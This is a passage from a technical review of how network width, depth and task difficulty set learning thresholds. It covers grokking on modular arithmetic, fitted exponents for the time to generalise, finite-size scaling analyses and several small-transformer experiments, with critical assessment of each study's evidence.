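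The model sometimes reached a correct verdict without a correct proof. In a check of 100 outputs from each subset, it gave the right verdict on 59% of the Imply statements, but only 1 of the 37 outputs that declared a statement true contained a valid proof. In the Or subset, all 32 such outputs had a valid proof. The models learned from fixed proofs, while many current reasoning models develop their own written steps through reinforcement learning, which might change how long and how useful the steps are.

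A separate study, *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026), suggests that the contrast between breadth and depth also appears outside logic. Models trained to find shortest paths did well on new maps but consistently failed on longer routes. Extra computation when answering improved their performance but did not remove this failure.

### Several exponents for one task

In transitive inference, the total number of symbols does not determine the threshold width. Four times as many symbols require twice the width if the extra symbols form new branches. If they lengthen existing branches, they require 4 times the width for direct answers and 16 times with written steps. A capacity-to-demand variable built from width and the number of symbols therefore fails to predict the transition, even within a single answer format. A variable built from width and depth, with breadth held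 fixed, may still work.

For direct answers, even the depth exponent γ may depend on the range tested. Together, the study's arguments for depth and breadth imply a threshold width proportional to the larger of D and √(B · D). While there are more branches than symbols per branch, √(B · D) is larger and γ for depth is 1/2, but γ rises to 1 once D exceeds B. A team that tested only depths below B would therefore see no sign of the steeper growth at greater depths.

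An exponent therefore holds only for a particular combination of task, difficulty measure and training method. Suppose a team measures γ = 1 for depth with direct answers and applies it to networks that write out the branch. For branches eight times as long, the team would predict that these networks need 8 times the width and 64 times the parameters, when they need 64 times the width and about 4,100 times the parameters.

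## Modular arithmetic and delayed generalisation

Modular addition appears to have a single measure of difficulty, the modulus p, at which counting returns to 0. When p = 97, for example, 50 + 60 equals 13. There are p² ordered pairs of numbers to add, or 9,409 in this example. Researchers train a network on some of these pairs and test it on the rest.

Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks trained on modular arithmetic often fit all their training pairs early but learn to answer the other pairs only much later, and abruptly. They called this grokking. In an example from *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), a network memorised its training pairs within 500 steps but needed about 3,500 to generalise. It generalised without this delay, after about 500 steps, when given more training pairs, and never generalised when given too few.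 *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) notes that regularisation also shortens the delay. The usual form is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step.

Grokking raises two questions about size and difficulty: how wide a network must be to learn the rule at all, and how long learning takes.

### Adding on a circle

A network can memorise each training pair separately, which doesn't help with the other pairs, or it can learn a general rule. The best-known rule, which Neel Nanda and colleagues found inside trained transformers in 2023, places the numbers on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn brings the count back to the start. The network can then score each possible answer c by

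cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For a prime p, this equals 1 only for the right answer.

Representing a symbol at one frequency takes two numbers, a cosine and a sine. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer scores just 2π²/p² or so below the right one, which is about 0.002 at p = 97. Adding frequencies widens this gap, because a wrong answer that scores close to the right one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

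To estimate roughly how many frequencies are enough, suppose the network averages the scores over m random frequencies. The scores of the wrong answers then scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(2m), and the highest reaches about √(ln p / m). Keeping it below one half takes m ≈ 4 · ln p, which at p = 97 is about 18 frequencies, or 37 numbers per symbol. The width needed to represent the rule with a comfortable gap therefore grows only as ln p, whereas using all the frequencies would take p − 1 numbers per symbol.

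### The width–modulus boundary

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, varied both the modulus p and the embedding width, which is the length of the vector that represents each number. Their networks have two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units after the embeddings. A heatmap of their results has a sharp diagonal boundary, with failures where the embedding width is below roughly p. They conclude that the required width is proportional to p. In the joint rule, this means that γ is 1 and the threshold is a fixed ratio of width to modulus.

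The evidence for this exponent is thin. The text of the paper doesn't list the embedding widths or give the number of runs or seeds in the sweep. The grid it describes, with moduli from 11 to 97, belongs to a different experiment, which varied an optimiser setting instead of the width. Acharya and Dhakal fitted no slope to the boundary, so an exponent of 0.9 or 1.1 might fit just as well. A boundary alone also can't show whether success curves at different moduli share a shape. Acharya and Dhakal counted a run as a failure if it had not generalised within a million steps, so some failures could be networks that learn slowly rather than ones that are too narrow.

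Acharya and Dhakal use the circle method to explain the boundary. They argue that a network needs room for p separate Fourier modes, the cosine and sine waves of different frequencies, and that a narrower embedding can't hold them. But the method works with far fewer frequencies, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the size of the generalising circuit as independent of p. Their explanation is therefore incomplete without a reason why training would fail to find the narrower solutions.

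Other networks succeed well below the diagonal. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) reports grokking at modulus 59 in transformers only 24 units wide. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers on modular division. At p = 113, the smallest networks that mastered both training and test pairs had slightly fewer than about 55,000 parameters. In their architecture, this corresponds to a width of at most about 40, roughly a third of the modulus. The constant in the boundary therefore depends on the network and how it is trained.

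The exponent might still be close to 1, for a different reason. The 55,000 figure is the number of parameters a network needs to memorise the training set. With half of all pairs in training, memorising the answers takes about ½ · p² · log₂ p bits, and Song and Ye measured a storage capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter in their transformers. If the smallest successful network always has about enough capacity to memorise the training set, its parameter count grows as p² · log p and its width roughly as p · √(log p), which gives an exponent of about 1.1 at p = 100. Song and Ye's ten main primes run only from 97 to 139, too narrow a range to test this.

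Small moduli are a further problem for the plain ratio. In the optimiser experiment, Acharya and Dhakal found that networks failed at every modulus below 23, took longest to generalise at 41, and did so without delay from 67 upwards. They attribute these failures, too, to a lack of capacity. But if the embedding width was the same throughout, the ratio of width to modulus was highest at the moduli where the networks failed.

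A shortage of examples is a more natural explanation, since there are only 289 pairs at p = 17. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a similar failure in ReLU networks trained on 30% of the pairs. The networks fell short of near-perfect accuracy at p = 61, with about 1,100 training examples, but exceeded 99% in all three seeds at each of six larger moduli up to 149. The researchers suspected that the small training set caused the failure. A larger p therefore gives the network more numbers to represent, but also many more examples of the same rule.

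### A law for the time to generalise

If a network is large enough, the remaining question is when it will generalise. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to a large sweep of networks with two hidden layers:

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

- T is the first step at which test accuracy exceeds 95%. It is the total time to generalise, including the time to memorise.
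- H is the width: 128, 256 or 512.
- D is the fraction of all pairs in the training set: 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.97.
- η is the learning rate, with four values from 0.001 to 0.03.
- λ is the strength of weight decay, with four values from 0.1 to 3.

With two tasks, addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, there are 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 384 configurations in total, each run with one seed. Training diverged in 28 of them. Of the 356 that ran to completion, 297 generalised within the limit of 150,000 steps, and the formula describes only those 297. It explains 73% of the variance in log T, or 82% with interaction terms between the settings.

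D measures how much of the task the network has seen, not how difficult the task is, and the modulus barely varies, so the formula has no exponent for difficulty. It does combine D with width, H, but D has a much larger effect. Doubling D cuts the time by a factor of 4.1, while doubling H cuts it by a factor of 1.2.

Suppose a team halves the training data and wants to keep the time to generalise the same. The width must then grow by a factor of

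2^(2.04/0.27) ≈ 190

However, this number is too uncertain to be of much use. Kataria gives the width exponent as −0.27, with a standard error of 0.10. Moving the exponent by one standard error in either direction changes the factor from 190 to about 46 or about 4,100. At the ends of a 95% interval, the factor is about 21 or about 200 million. The formula supports the claim that data matters more than width in this sweep, but not an estimate of how much of one can substitute for the other.

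*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking* (Kataria, conference abstract) notes that the width exponent comes from only three widths. Over the fourfold range they span, the formula predicts a speed-up by a factor of 1.45. When Kataria left out one width and predicted its times from the other two, the median error was a factor of 1.43. The predicted effect of width is thus about as large as a typical prediction error.

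The width exponent also depends on the other settings. With a stricter threshold of 99% test accuracy, it drops to −0.19. In the model with interactions, the term for width and learning rate is +0.35. Kataria takes this to mean that wider networks benefit more from a higher learning rate, but the positive sign implies the opposite, because it means extra width saves less time as the learning rate rises. The same term makes the width exponent vary with the learning rate. The exponent shifts between the lowest and highest rates by about 0.5 if the logarithms are to base 10 and by about 1.2 if they are natural. Either shift is larger than the exponent, so extra width might speed up generalisation at one learning rate and slow it at another.

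Leaving out the 59 runs that had not generalised by the limit may also distort the exponents, because it removes the slowest cases. Many of these runs had weak weight decay. Fewer than 60% of the configurations with λ = 0.1 generalised, compared with nearly all of those with λ of at least 1. Kataria also fitted a survival model to all 356 runs, treating the 59 as unfinished. The exponents kept their signs, but Kataria doesn't report their sizes.

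The timing varies somewhat between seeds. In ten configurations that Kataria repeated with five seeds each, the median spread was 8% of the mean time. Kataria reports a largest spread of 18% in the text, but the results table includes one configuration with a spread of 68%, in which one of the five runs failed to generalise.

The time to generalise may also not follow a power law in the data fraction, D. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) argues that grokking happens near a critical fraction, below which the network never generalises perfectly, and that training is slow close to it. If, for illustration, the critical fraction were 0.25 and the time were inversely proportional to the distance from it, the fitted exponent would be about −3.1 between D = 0.3 and D = 0.5, but −1.6 between D = 0.5 and D = 0.97. An overall exponent near −2 could be an average over such a curve.

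Width can shift this critical fraction. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), wider networks reached near-perfect accuracy on modular addition with fewer training pairs. Near the threshold, a small increase in width could therefore determine whether a network generalises. A formula fitted only to successful runs leaves out this effect.

Where a wider network generalises in fewer steps, it still needs more computation in total. The work per step grows roughly as H², so the total up to generalisation grows as H^1.73, and doubling the width multiplies it by 3.3. Halving the number of steps would take either a network 13 times as wide or 41% more training data.

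### Memorising and generalising on different schedules

Song and Ye varied both network size and modulus, so their results are more informative about a capacity-to-demand variable. They trained transformers with widths between 10 and 1,000 on ten prime moduli, with ten seeds for each combination, and measured generalisation time and memorisation time. The generalisation time is the number of epochs (passes through the training set) until accuracy on unseen pairs reaches 99%. The memorisation time is the number of epochs a network of the same size needs to fit an equally large set of random answers, which have no rule to discover.

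Memorisation time depends mainly on the capacity fraction f, which is the number of bits in the dataset divided by the number of bits the network can store. When Song and Ye plotted memorisation time against f, the points for different datasets fell roughly on one curve, close to 12 · e^(11.1 · f) epochs for f between 0.02 and 0.51. This relationship is only approximate, since a second fit, to the main sweep, gives 2.9 · e^(15.5 · f), which differs from the first by factors of up to about 4 over the same range.

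The generalisation time follows a different rule. With P for the number of parameters, the best fit is

T_gen ∝ p^(−0.45) · P^(−1.11)

A larger modulus p shortens T_gen at a fixed network size. The number of parameters needed to reach a given T_gen therefore scales as p^(−0.41), and the exponent ratio is negative.

Whether T_gen rises or falls with the modulus p depends on the unit of time. An epoch contains about p²/2 examples, so it takes more computation at a larger modulus. Measured in examples processed, T_gen grows as p^1.55 at a fixed model size, and the number of parameters needed to generalise in a given time grows as p^1.4, so the network's width grows as about p^0.7. The exponent for p is uncertain because the fitted law predicts that T_gen changes by only about 18% over the ten primes.

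*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) also reports faster learning at larger moduli. In 49 runs at seven moduli, the average delay between memorising and generalising fell from 2,086 steps at p = 53 to 585 at p = 127. The paper's theory instead predicts that the delay grows as log p in very wide networks. The researchers attribute the difference to the finite width of their networks, in which the weights of the memorising solution became smaller as p grew, so weight decay had to shrink them less.

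Model size has a far stronger effect in Song and Ye's results than in Kataria's formula. Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples P, cuts T_gen by a factor of 4.7 in Song and Ye's results and 1.2 in Kataria's formula. The two studies differ in architecture and width range, and the transformers include very small networks that barely have the capacity for the task. Kataria also pooled 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, while Song and Ye kept both fixed in their main sweep. A width exponent from one of these settings can't be applied to the other.

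Comparing the two times predicts the network size at which grokking begins. If a network generalises faster than it memorises, there is no delay. As networks grow, memorisation time falls more steeply than generalisation time, and at some size memorisation becomes faster. Song and Ye compared this predicted size with the size of the smallest network that showed a delay in all ten seeds. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.99, but grokking began at sizes about 32% smaller than predicted.

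For p = 113, the fitted laws cross at about 240,000 parameters, more than four times the size needed to memorise the training set, and again at about 5 million. Grokking should therefore occur between these two sizes, and larger networks should again generalise without delay. The range narrows as p grows and closes at a critical prime of about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Song and Ye's tests at larger primes supported the general trend but not the exact boundary, as they found five cases of consistent grokking above 168, at p = 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

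A closed band means that at least one of ten seeds generalises with no delay at these primes, not that the networks fail. Using more seeds would make this criterion easier to meet. The delay is also a poor guide to capacity, because it is the difference between the memorisation and generalisation times, which depend on network size and modulus in different ways. A single capacity-to-demand variable may predict when a network memorises, but it can't also predict the delay unless the generalisation time depends on the same variable.

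### Which variable counts as the size of the system

Finite-size scaling needs a measure of system size, and researchers disagree about which measure to use for grokking. Bi and colleagues use the modulus and regard a wider network as a different kind of system, though they don't claim the modulus is the only possible choice. They kept their transformers at a width of 128 and varied the modulus and the fraction of pairs used for training. Their main sweep covers 13 primes and 10 training fractions, and a finer sweep covers 6 primes and 11 fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination of prime and fraction.

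Instead of accuracy, they measured how the network organises its internal activity. Activity over many inputs varies along many directions, and grokking concentrates the variation in a few of them. Bi and colleagues define

m = ln(variance along the top five directions / variance along all the others)

If the top five directions hold half of the variance, m is 0. If they hold 90%, m is 2.2.

To locate the transition, they used a quantity that the physicist Kurt Binder introduced for simulated magnets, the Binder cumulant:

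U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3 · ⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for an average, here over the 50 seeds. In a magnet, m is the magnetisation. When the magnet is hot, m follows a bell curve around zero, which gives ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3 · ⟨m²⟩² and U = 0. When it is cold, m takes one of two opposite values, and U = 2/3. At the critical point between these extremes, changing the system size multiplies ⟨m⁴⟩ and ⟨m²⟩² by the same factor. This factor cancels in U, so U is the same for every size and the curves for different sizes cross there.

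Bi and colleagues use an m that is always positive, so the values 0 and 2/3 don't carry over to grokking. They rely only on the crossings and call U a "Binder-like" cumulant. The curves for different primes cross near a training fraction of 0.39 in the main sweep and 0.418 in the finer sweep. Neither sweep shows a significant drift with p. If the crossing stays near 0.4, the required share of pairs doesn't depend on the modulus, but the required number grows as p², from about 1,100 at p = 53 to 63,000 at p = 397.

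The location of the crossing is less precise than these figures suggest. The curves cross in many places, and the researchers kept only the crossings on what they identified as the main branch. A different summary of the main sweep puts the crossing at 0.411. The gap between 0.390 and 0.418 is also larger than the spread of 0.019 they report for the finer sweep.

Bi and colleagues also asked whether the transition would stay blurred for very large p. If so, the variation of m between seeds should level off as p grows. A power law without a ceiling fitted the peak variation much better than the levelling curve they tried. This counts against that curve, but one that levels off more slowly might fit better.

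They could not determine whether m would change continuously or jump in a very large system. A jump would split the seeds near the transition into two groups. If a share r of the seeds had the same positive value of m and the rest had values near zero, U would be 1 − 1/(3r), which is negative when r is below a third. In the finer sweep, the lowest value of U extrapolates to −0.67 for very large p, which would correspond to r = 1/5 if the seeds split this way. But the measured values of m form a single group even at the largest primes, so the evidence for a jump is mixed.

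*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, from October 2026, also uses p as the size, but follows the transition over training time instead of training fraction. For each run, the researchers recorded the epoch at which test accuracy first reached 50%. The spread of these epochs across runs, relative to their mean, shrinks as p^(−1/ν), with ν = 1.40, so doubling the modulus reduces the relative spread by about 39%. The collapse estimates of ν, 1.50 and 1.39, are close to 1.40.

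The researchers also estimated ν using renormalisation. They ordered the 500 neurons so that strongly interacting ones were neighbours, merged them in pairs and calculated how the strength of the interactions changed. This gave ν = 1.44, within about 3% of the direct estimate.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation fits 65 measured points with two equations of three coefficients each, but five of the points carry about 97% of the weight. In addition, merging neurons changes the scale of the network, whereas the direct estimate changes the scale of the task. The paper explicitly assumes that one exponent governs both, and none of its experiments vary the number of neurons.

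Wang does use network size. The main experiment covers transformers of six widths from 24 to 128, with 6,635 to 115,003 parameters, all at modulus 59. At each stage of training, Wang takes the gradient, which says how each parameter should change, and feeds it into a simulation originally designed for earthquakes. The largest 10% of the entries pass part of their value to neighbours on a random graph, which can push those neighbours over the threshold too. The size of the largest cascade grows as N^D, where N is the number of parameters. (D is an exponent here, unrelated to the data fraction.)

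D averages 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. In networks that never generalised, D stayed above 1. In a repeat at modulus 47, D also fell from above 1 to below it. The simulation always starts with a tenth of the entries active, so cascade sizes grow roughly in proportion to N almost by construction. Random gradients also give D = 1. The signal is therefore the small shift from above 1 to below it. Wang aligns the runs by when they grok before fitting D, so the result can't show how the timing of grokking depends on width.

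*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) also measures size in parameters, using networks with 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters. It tests three strengths of weight decay, with ten seeds for each combination of size and weight decay tested, and describes this grid as too sparse for a full data collapse.

### Whether the results can be combined

The three main designs differ in more than the choice of size:

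| | Bi and colleagues | *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Modulus, 53 to 397 | Modulus, seven values | Parameters, 6,635 to 115,003 |
| Held fixed | Width 128 | 500 hidden units | Modulus 59, repeated at 47 |
| Varied across the transition | Fraction of pairs in training | Training time | Training time, aligned at grokking |
| Measured quantity | Concentration of internal activity | Test accuracy and its timing | Size of gradient cascades |
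| Main result | Curves cross near 0.39 to 0.42 | ν ≈ 1.4 to 1.5 | D falls from 1.12 to 0.92 |

The exponents can't be averaged or used to check one another. Bi and colleagues tried to estimate 1/ν, but their values ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on the pair of primes. The 0.71 from the October paper is within that range, but so is almost any plausible value. The 0.71 also describes a window in training time, while Bi and colleagues' values describe a window in the fraction of training pairs, and no experiment has shown that the two windows narrow at the same rate. Wang's D describes how cascades grow with the network, not how a transition narrows, so it is a different kind of exponent from ν.

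The objection to using width has some merit, because a wider network can represent more functions and may also need a different learning rate. Increasing p also changes more than the task. The network of Bi and colleagues gains an embedding and an output for every extra number. With 40% of the pairs in training, their limit of 40,000 steps amounts to more than 13,000 passes through the data at p = 53 and only about 320 at p = 397. The ratio of width to modulus falls from 2.4 to 0.32 over the same range. They acknowledge that the network's capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger moduli.

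If the boundary that Acharya and Dhakal found held for all networks, a transformer of width 128 should stop generalising at moduli above roughly 128. But in the finer sweep of Bi and colleagues, which used six primes above 128, the crossings are close together near 0.418. Crossings in m do not directly measure accuracy, but they show no sign of a breakdown at that point. Together with the narrow transformers that Wang and Song and Ye trained, this suggests that the boundary is specific to the networks in which it appeared.

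A direct test would vary width and modulus together. If the ratio of width to modulus is enough to predict the success rate, a network of width 128 at p = 53 and one of width 256 at p = 107 should have nearly the same success rate at every training fraction, provided both train long enough. Bi and colleagues and the October paper each used a single width, and the two moduli in Wang's experiments differ by only about a quarter. Song and Ye come closest to this test, with a hundredfold range of widths, but their main primes differ by a factor of only 1.4.

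## Small networks on tasks of graded difficulty

In the joint rule, the width exponent is the same at every difficulty. If extra width helps more on a hard version of a task than on an easy one, the rule fails, and an exponent measured on easy versions predicts poorly how width affects hard ones. The experiments on modular addition hardly test this, but tasks with several levels of difficulty allow a more direct comparison.

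### Learning times at three levels

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six transformers ranging from 128 to 1,024 units wide and from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each network learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing numbers, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task has three levels of difficulty. Addition problems, for example, use numbers with one, two or three digits. In modular arithmetic, the network gives the remainder when a number is divided by p, where p is at most 7, 13 or 23.

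A network counts as having learned a level once its accuracy is at least 50% in three saved copies in a row. This happened in 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and network. Both exceptions involved multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers. The smallest network never learned to do this, and Billa stopped training the largest after 18,000 steps, before it was likely to have learned.

With so few failures, success rates provide almost no information about the exponents a and b. The number of training steps is more informative. If it followed a similar joint rule, its width exponent would be the same at all three levels. The table compares the networks of width 128 and 768 on the three slowest tasks.

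| Task | Level | Steps at width 128 | Steps at width 768 | Exponent of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 1 | 3,200 | 1,500 | −0.42 |
| | 2 | 6,500 | 3,600 | −0.33 |
| | 3 | 16,000 | 6,000 | −0.55 |
| Addition | 1 | 2,000 | 1,100 | −0.33 |
| | 2 | 5,700 | 3,500 | −0.27 |
| | 3 | 7,500 | 7,900 | +0.03 |
| Multiplication | 1 | 1,600 | 500 | −0.65 |
| | 2 | 6,900 | 3,500 | −0.38 |
| | 3 | not learned | 43,000 | |

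The exponents change with difficulty, in different directions for different tasks. Width helps more at level 3 than at level 2 in modular arithmetic, but it helps less as addition and multiplication get harder. For multiplication at level 3, the exponent between widths 192 and 768 is only −0.16.

A changing exponent rules out a fixed power law for the learning time, but a single capacity-to-demand variable could still work. If the time falls steeply while a network is barely large enough and then levels off, a harder task would have a steeper curve over the same widths, as in modular arithmetic. The curve for level 3 should then be the curve for level 2 shifted to larger widths. In modular arithmetic, a fourfold shift fits fairly well. Level 2 took 6,500 steps at width 128 and 5,100 at width 192, while level 3 took 6,200 steps at width 512 and 6,000 at width 768. Addition doesn't allow this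 comparison, because even the fastest network at level 3 took longer than the slowest at level 2.

### What else changed with width

These exponents don't isolate the effect of width. The networks have 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 12 layers, so depth grows sixfold between the two columns of the table. The learning rate also drops to a third of its value between widths 320 and 512.

Depth alone could make the exponents differ between levels. Watanabe (2026) found in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* that adding layers to these networks, which lack the nonlinear step between layers, improves the training-time exponent on difficult tasks but not on easy ones. If Billa's transformers behave similarly, the greater depth of the larger networks would save more time at level 3 than at level 2, and the difference would look like an effect of width.

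Only the two largest networks have the same depth and learning rate. Between them, the exponents for modular arithmetic are nearly equal, at −0.10 for level 2 and −0.12 for level 3. These estimates are rough, because the two networks' times differ by only 100 steps at level 2 and 200 at level 3, and Billa saved the networks only every 100 steps at this stage.

The number of runs is small too. Billa trained each size with three seeds and reports that learning times on hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds. Much of the contrast in modular arithmetic arises because the smallest network learned level 3 slowly. Without that network, the exponents between widths 192 and 768 are −0.25 at level 2 and −0.30 at level 3.

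The exponent for addition is even more sensitive. At level 3 and width 128, the network took 7,500 steps in the main results, but the unmodified network in a separate experiment on freezing layers took 19,500. Using 19,500 instead changes the exponent from +0.03 to −0.50, so width appears to help more at level 3 than at the easier levels.

The networks may also have memorized answers instead of learning modular arithmetic as a rule. Level 3 has only about 720 possible questions, and by step 6,000 a network has seen each of them about 22 times on average. If the networks did memorize answers, the harder levels differ partly in how many there are to store, which rises from about 310 at level 2 to about 720 at level 3. Billa's results therefore give reason to doubt that one width exponent holds at every level, but they don't provide reliable values for the exponents.

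### An internal warning sign

A change inside a network that reliably came before a new ability could warn of the ability without a fitted exponent. Billa looked for one in the last layer, using a measure of how many directions its activity spreads over:

R = exp(−Σ sᵢ · ln sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the strength of the i-th direction, scaled so that the strengths add up to 1. R is 10 if the activity spreads equally over exactly ten directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates.

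In the first 200 to 1,000 steps of training, R fell sharply for all tasks and then recovered. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the lowest point came before the network learned the task in all 54 combinations of task, size and seed. The larger networks learned the easier tasks, such as copying, while R was still falling, so there was no warning. This warning therefore appears only when a task is hard for a network of that size. Across all three levels of the hard tasks, the lowest point came before learning in 89% of cases at widths 512 and 768, presumably because one-digit problems are no longer hard for networks that large.

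This is a weaker warning than 54 out of 54 suggests. R reaches its lowest point within about 1,000 steps whatever the task, and the networks needed at least 2,600 steps to learn the hard tasks at level 2, so the low point would come first on any task learned that late.

The lowest value of R separates hard tasks from easy ones in 93% of comparisons, but within either group it predicts the order in which a network learns the tasks no better than chance.

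The sign also does not guarantee that the ability will follow. Billa tested it on logical deduction puzzles in two Pythia language models. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, R reached its minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still zero at step 10,000 and reached 50% only at step 143,000. In the 410-million-parameter model, R gave the same warning, with its minimum also at step 32, but accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

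### Exponents that change with memory delay

Matsumura and Haga (2025), in *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks*, measured how the exponents change with difficulty in a different kind of network. They studied reservoir networks, in which N units feed their outputs back into one another through fixed random connections. Training adjusts only the final weighted sum that produces the answer. The network receives a stream of random bits and has to output whether the current bit differs from the one k steps earlier. A longer delay k makes the task harder because the network has to retain each bit for longer.

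The researchers varied the strength of the input. When the input is weak, each unit responds almost in proportion to it, so the network is nearly linear and can't compare the two bits. Above a certain strength, performance rises steeply. The researchers fitted this rise with an S-shaped curve of the same form as the joint rule, with input strength in place of width and an adjustable maximum. Dividing the input strength by the cube root of the noise level made the curves for different noise levels coincide.

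For networks of at least 2,200 units, the location and sharpness of the transition follow power laws:

- The input strength at the transition falls as N^(−β).
- The steepest slope of the performance curve grows as N^α.

Both α and β increase with the delay, so the location moves faster with network size on harder tasks. For example, if β were 0.2 at a short delay and 0.4 at a long one (made-up values), doubling the number of units would lower the required input strength by 13% and 24%, respectively.

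α is larger than β at every delay tested. If the curves kept their shape on a logarithmic axis, the two exponents would be equal, because halving the input strength at which the transition occurs would double the slope. Since α is larger, the transition also gets narrower relative to its location as the network grows, roughly by a factor of N^(α − β). Matsumura and Haga take this as a sign that performance would jump discontinuously in an infinitely large network.

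A joint rule with fixed exponents is not enough for this system, because β differs between delays, so the number of extra units that a longer delay requires depends on the input strength. But the measured exponents may not be final, since longer delays might need larger networks before the power laws settle. The researchers also couldn't tell what values α and β approach as the delay grows. The result may not carry over to networks in which training adjusts the internal connections.

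### Which sorting algorithm a network learns

Width and difficulty can also determine how a network solves a task, even when it always succeeds. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers drawn from 1 to N. Removing the second attention layer made no difference in some networks, but in the others it reduced the share of correctly sorted lists to almost zero. They call these solutions single-stage and two-stage, respectively.

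Networks learned the two-stage solution more often as the vocabulary size, N, increased, and less often as the width increased. With a vocabulary of 64 numbers, nearly all networks learned the single-stage solution, while with 512 numbers most learned the two-stage one. A larger vocabulary probably makes neighbouring numbers harder for one attention layer to tell apart. With a vocabulary of 256, all 70 networks learned the two-stage solution at width 32, and none of 70 did at width 80. The two solutions were equally common between widths 60 and 62.

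This is a sharp transition in width, measured with many seeds. The change from 90% to 10% happens within a factor of 2.5 in width, so by the 81 formula the width exponent for the choice of solution is at least about 4.8. Finding γ would also require the width at which the two solutions are equally common for at least one other vocabulary size.

Even a good fit would hold only for a particular way of setting the starting weights. In one set of runs with a vocabulary of 128, 26% of networks learned the two-stage solution when the starting weights in both layers had a typical size of 0.01. All 100 networks learned it when the typical size was raised to 0.013 in the second layer, and none did when it was raised to 0.012 in the first layer.

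The choice matters because only the two-stage networks could sort much longer lists than those in training. Longer lists contain more numbers that are close together, which single-stage networks often confuse. At a vocabulary of 256, a network of width 80 is therefore less likely to sort long lists correctly than one of width 32, although both sort lists of 16 perfectly. The joint rule would need a negative width exponent over this range to describe success on long lists. This effect depends on the architecture, since single-stage networks with two attention heads per layer sorted long lists well.

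### Depth that width cannot replace

On some tasks, a wider network does not make up for missing layers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number is a weighted sum of the two before it, modulo 127. If both weights are 1, a sequence might start 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. In the hardest version the transformers learned, each sequence followed one of two rules, with no label showing which, and some of its numbers were hidden.

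At a width of 1,024, two-layer and four-layer networks failed on this version, and a six-layer network succeeded. A two-layer network of width 4,096 also failed, although it has more than five times as many weights in its layers as the six-layer network. A forecast based on parameter count would have ranked these two networks in the wrong order.

The advantage of depth depends on the version of the task. When all sequences followed a single known rule, widening a two-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 was enough for it to succeed despite the hidden numbers. The researchers found that networks solve this version with equivalent formulas. If each number is the sum of the previous two, then the ninth number is also twice the seventh plus the sixth, so the network can predict it without the eighth. A wider layer can hold more of these formulas at once, whereas a deeper network could work out the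 hidden numbers one after another.

The failures also don't prove that the smaller networks lacked capacity. A four-layer network of width 1,024 exceeded 98% accuracy when it learned the two rules one at a time, or when it first learned both without hidden numbers. Six layers were necessary only among the networks trained on everything at once, and only within the training time allowed.

It is uncertain how to measure the difficulty of these tasks. The number of rules is an unreliable measure, because the two-layer network of width 1,024 learned ten rules when a label identified the rule at each step, but only two when it had to infer the rule. The number of earlier terms in a rule is no better, because some rules can be rewritten with fewer terms. For example, if each number is the sum of the previous three, it also equals twice the previous number minus the one four places back. Chen and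 colleagues found that networks often learned such shortcuts, and that some four-term rules were learnable only when a two-term shortcut existed.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, measured the effects of depth and width on the same task. Their transformers read a series of instructions for rearranging five objects and had to give the overall rearrangement after each instruction. A deep network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Each round doubles the length it can handle, so the number of layers needs to grow only as the logarithm of the length n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough.

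They then trained networks of different sizes and recorded the longest series that each size could handle with at least 95% accuracy, taking the best of several seeds. The results fit two formulas:

layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8 (at width 512)

n = 7.2 · log₂ w − 41.7 (with 6 layers)

Doubling the depth from 6 to 12 layers raises the length from about 23 to 55 instructions according to the first formula, while doubling the width adds only about 7 instructions according to the second. A six-layer network would need a width of about 11,500 to reach 55 instructions, more than 22 times the width of the 12-layer network.

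In the second formula, the required width grows exponentially with n, so the exponent ratio γ is not fixed. Its local value is about n/10, or 1 at 10 instructions and 3 at 30. A team that estimated γ from short series would badly underestimate the width needed for long ones.

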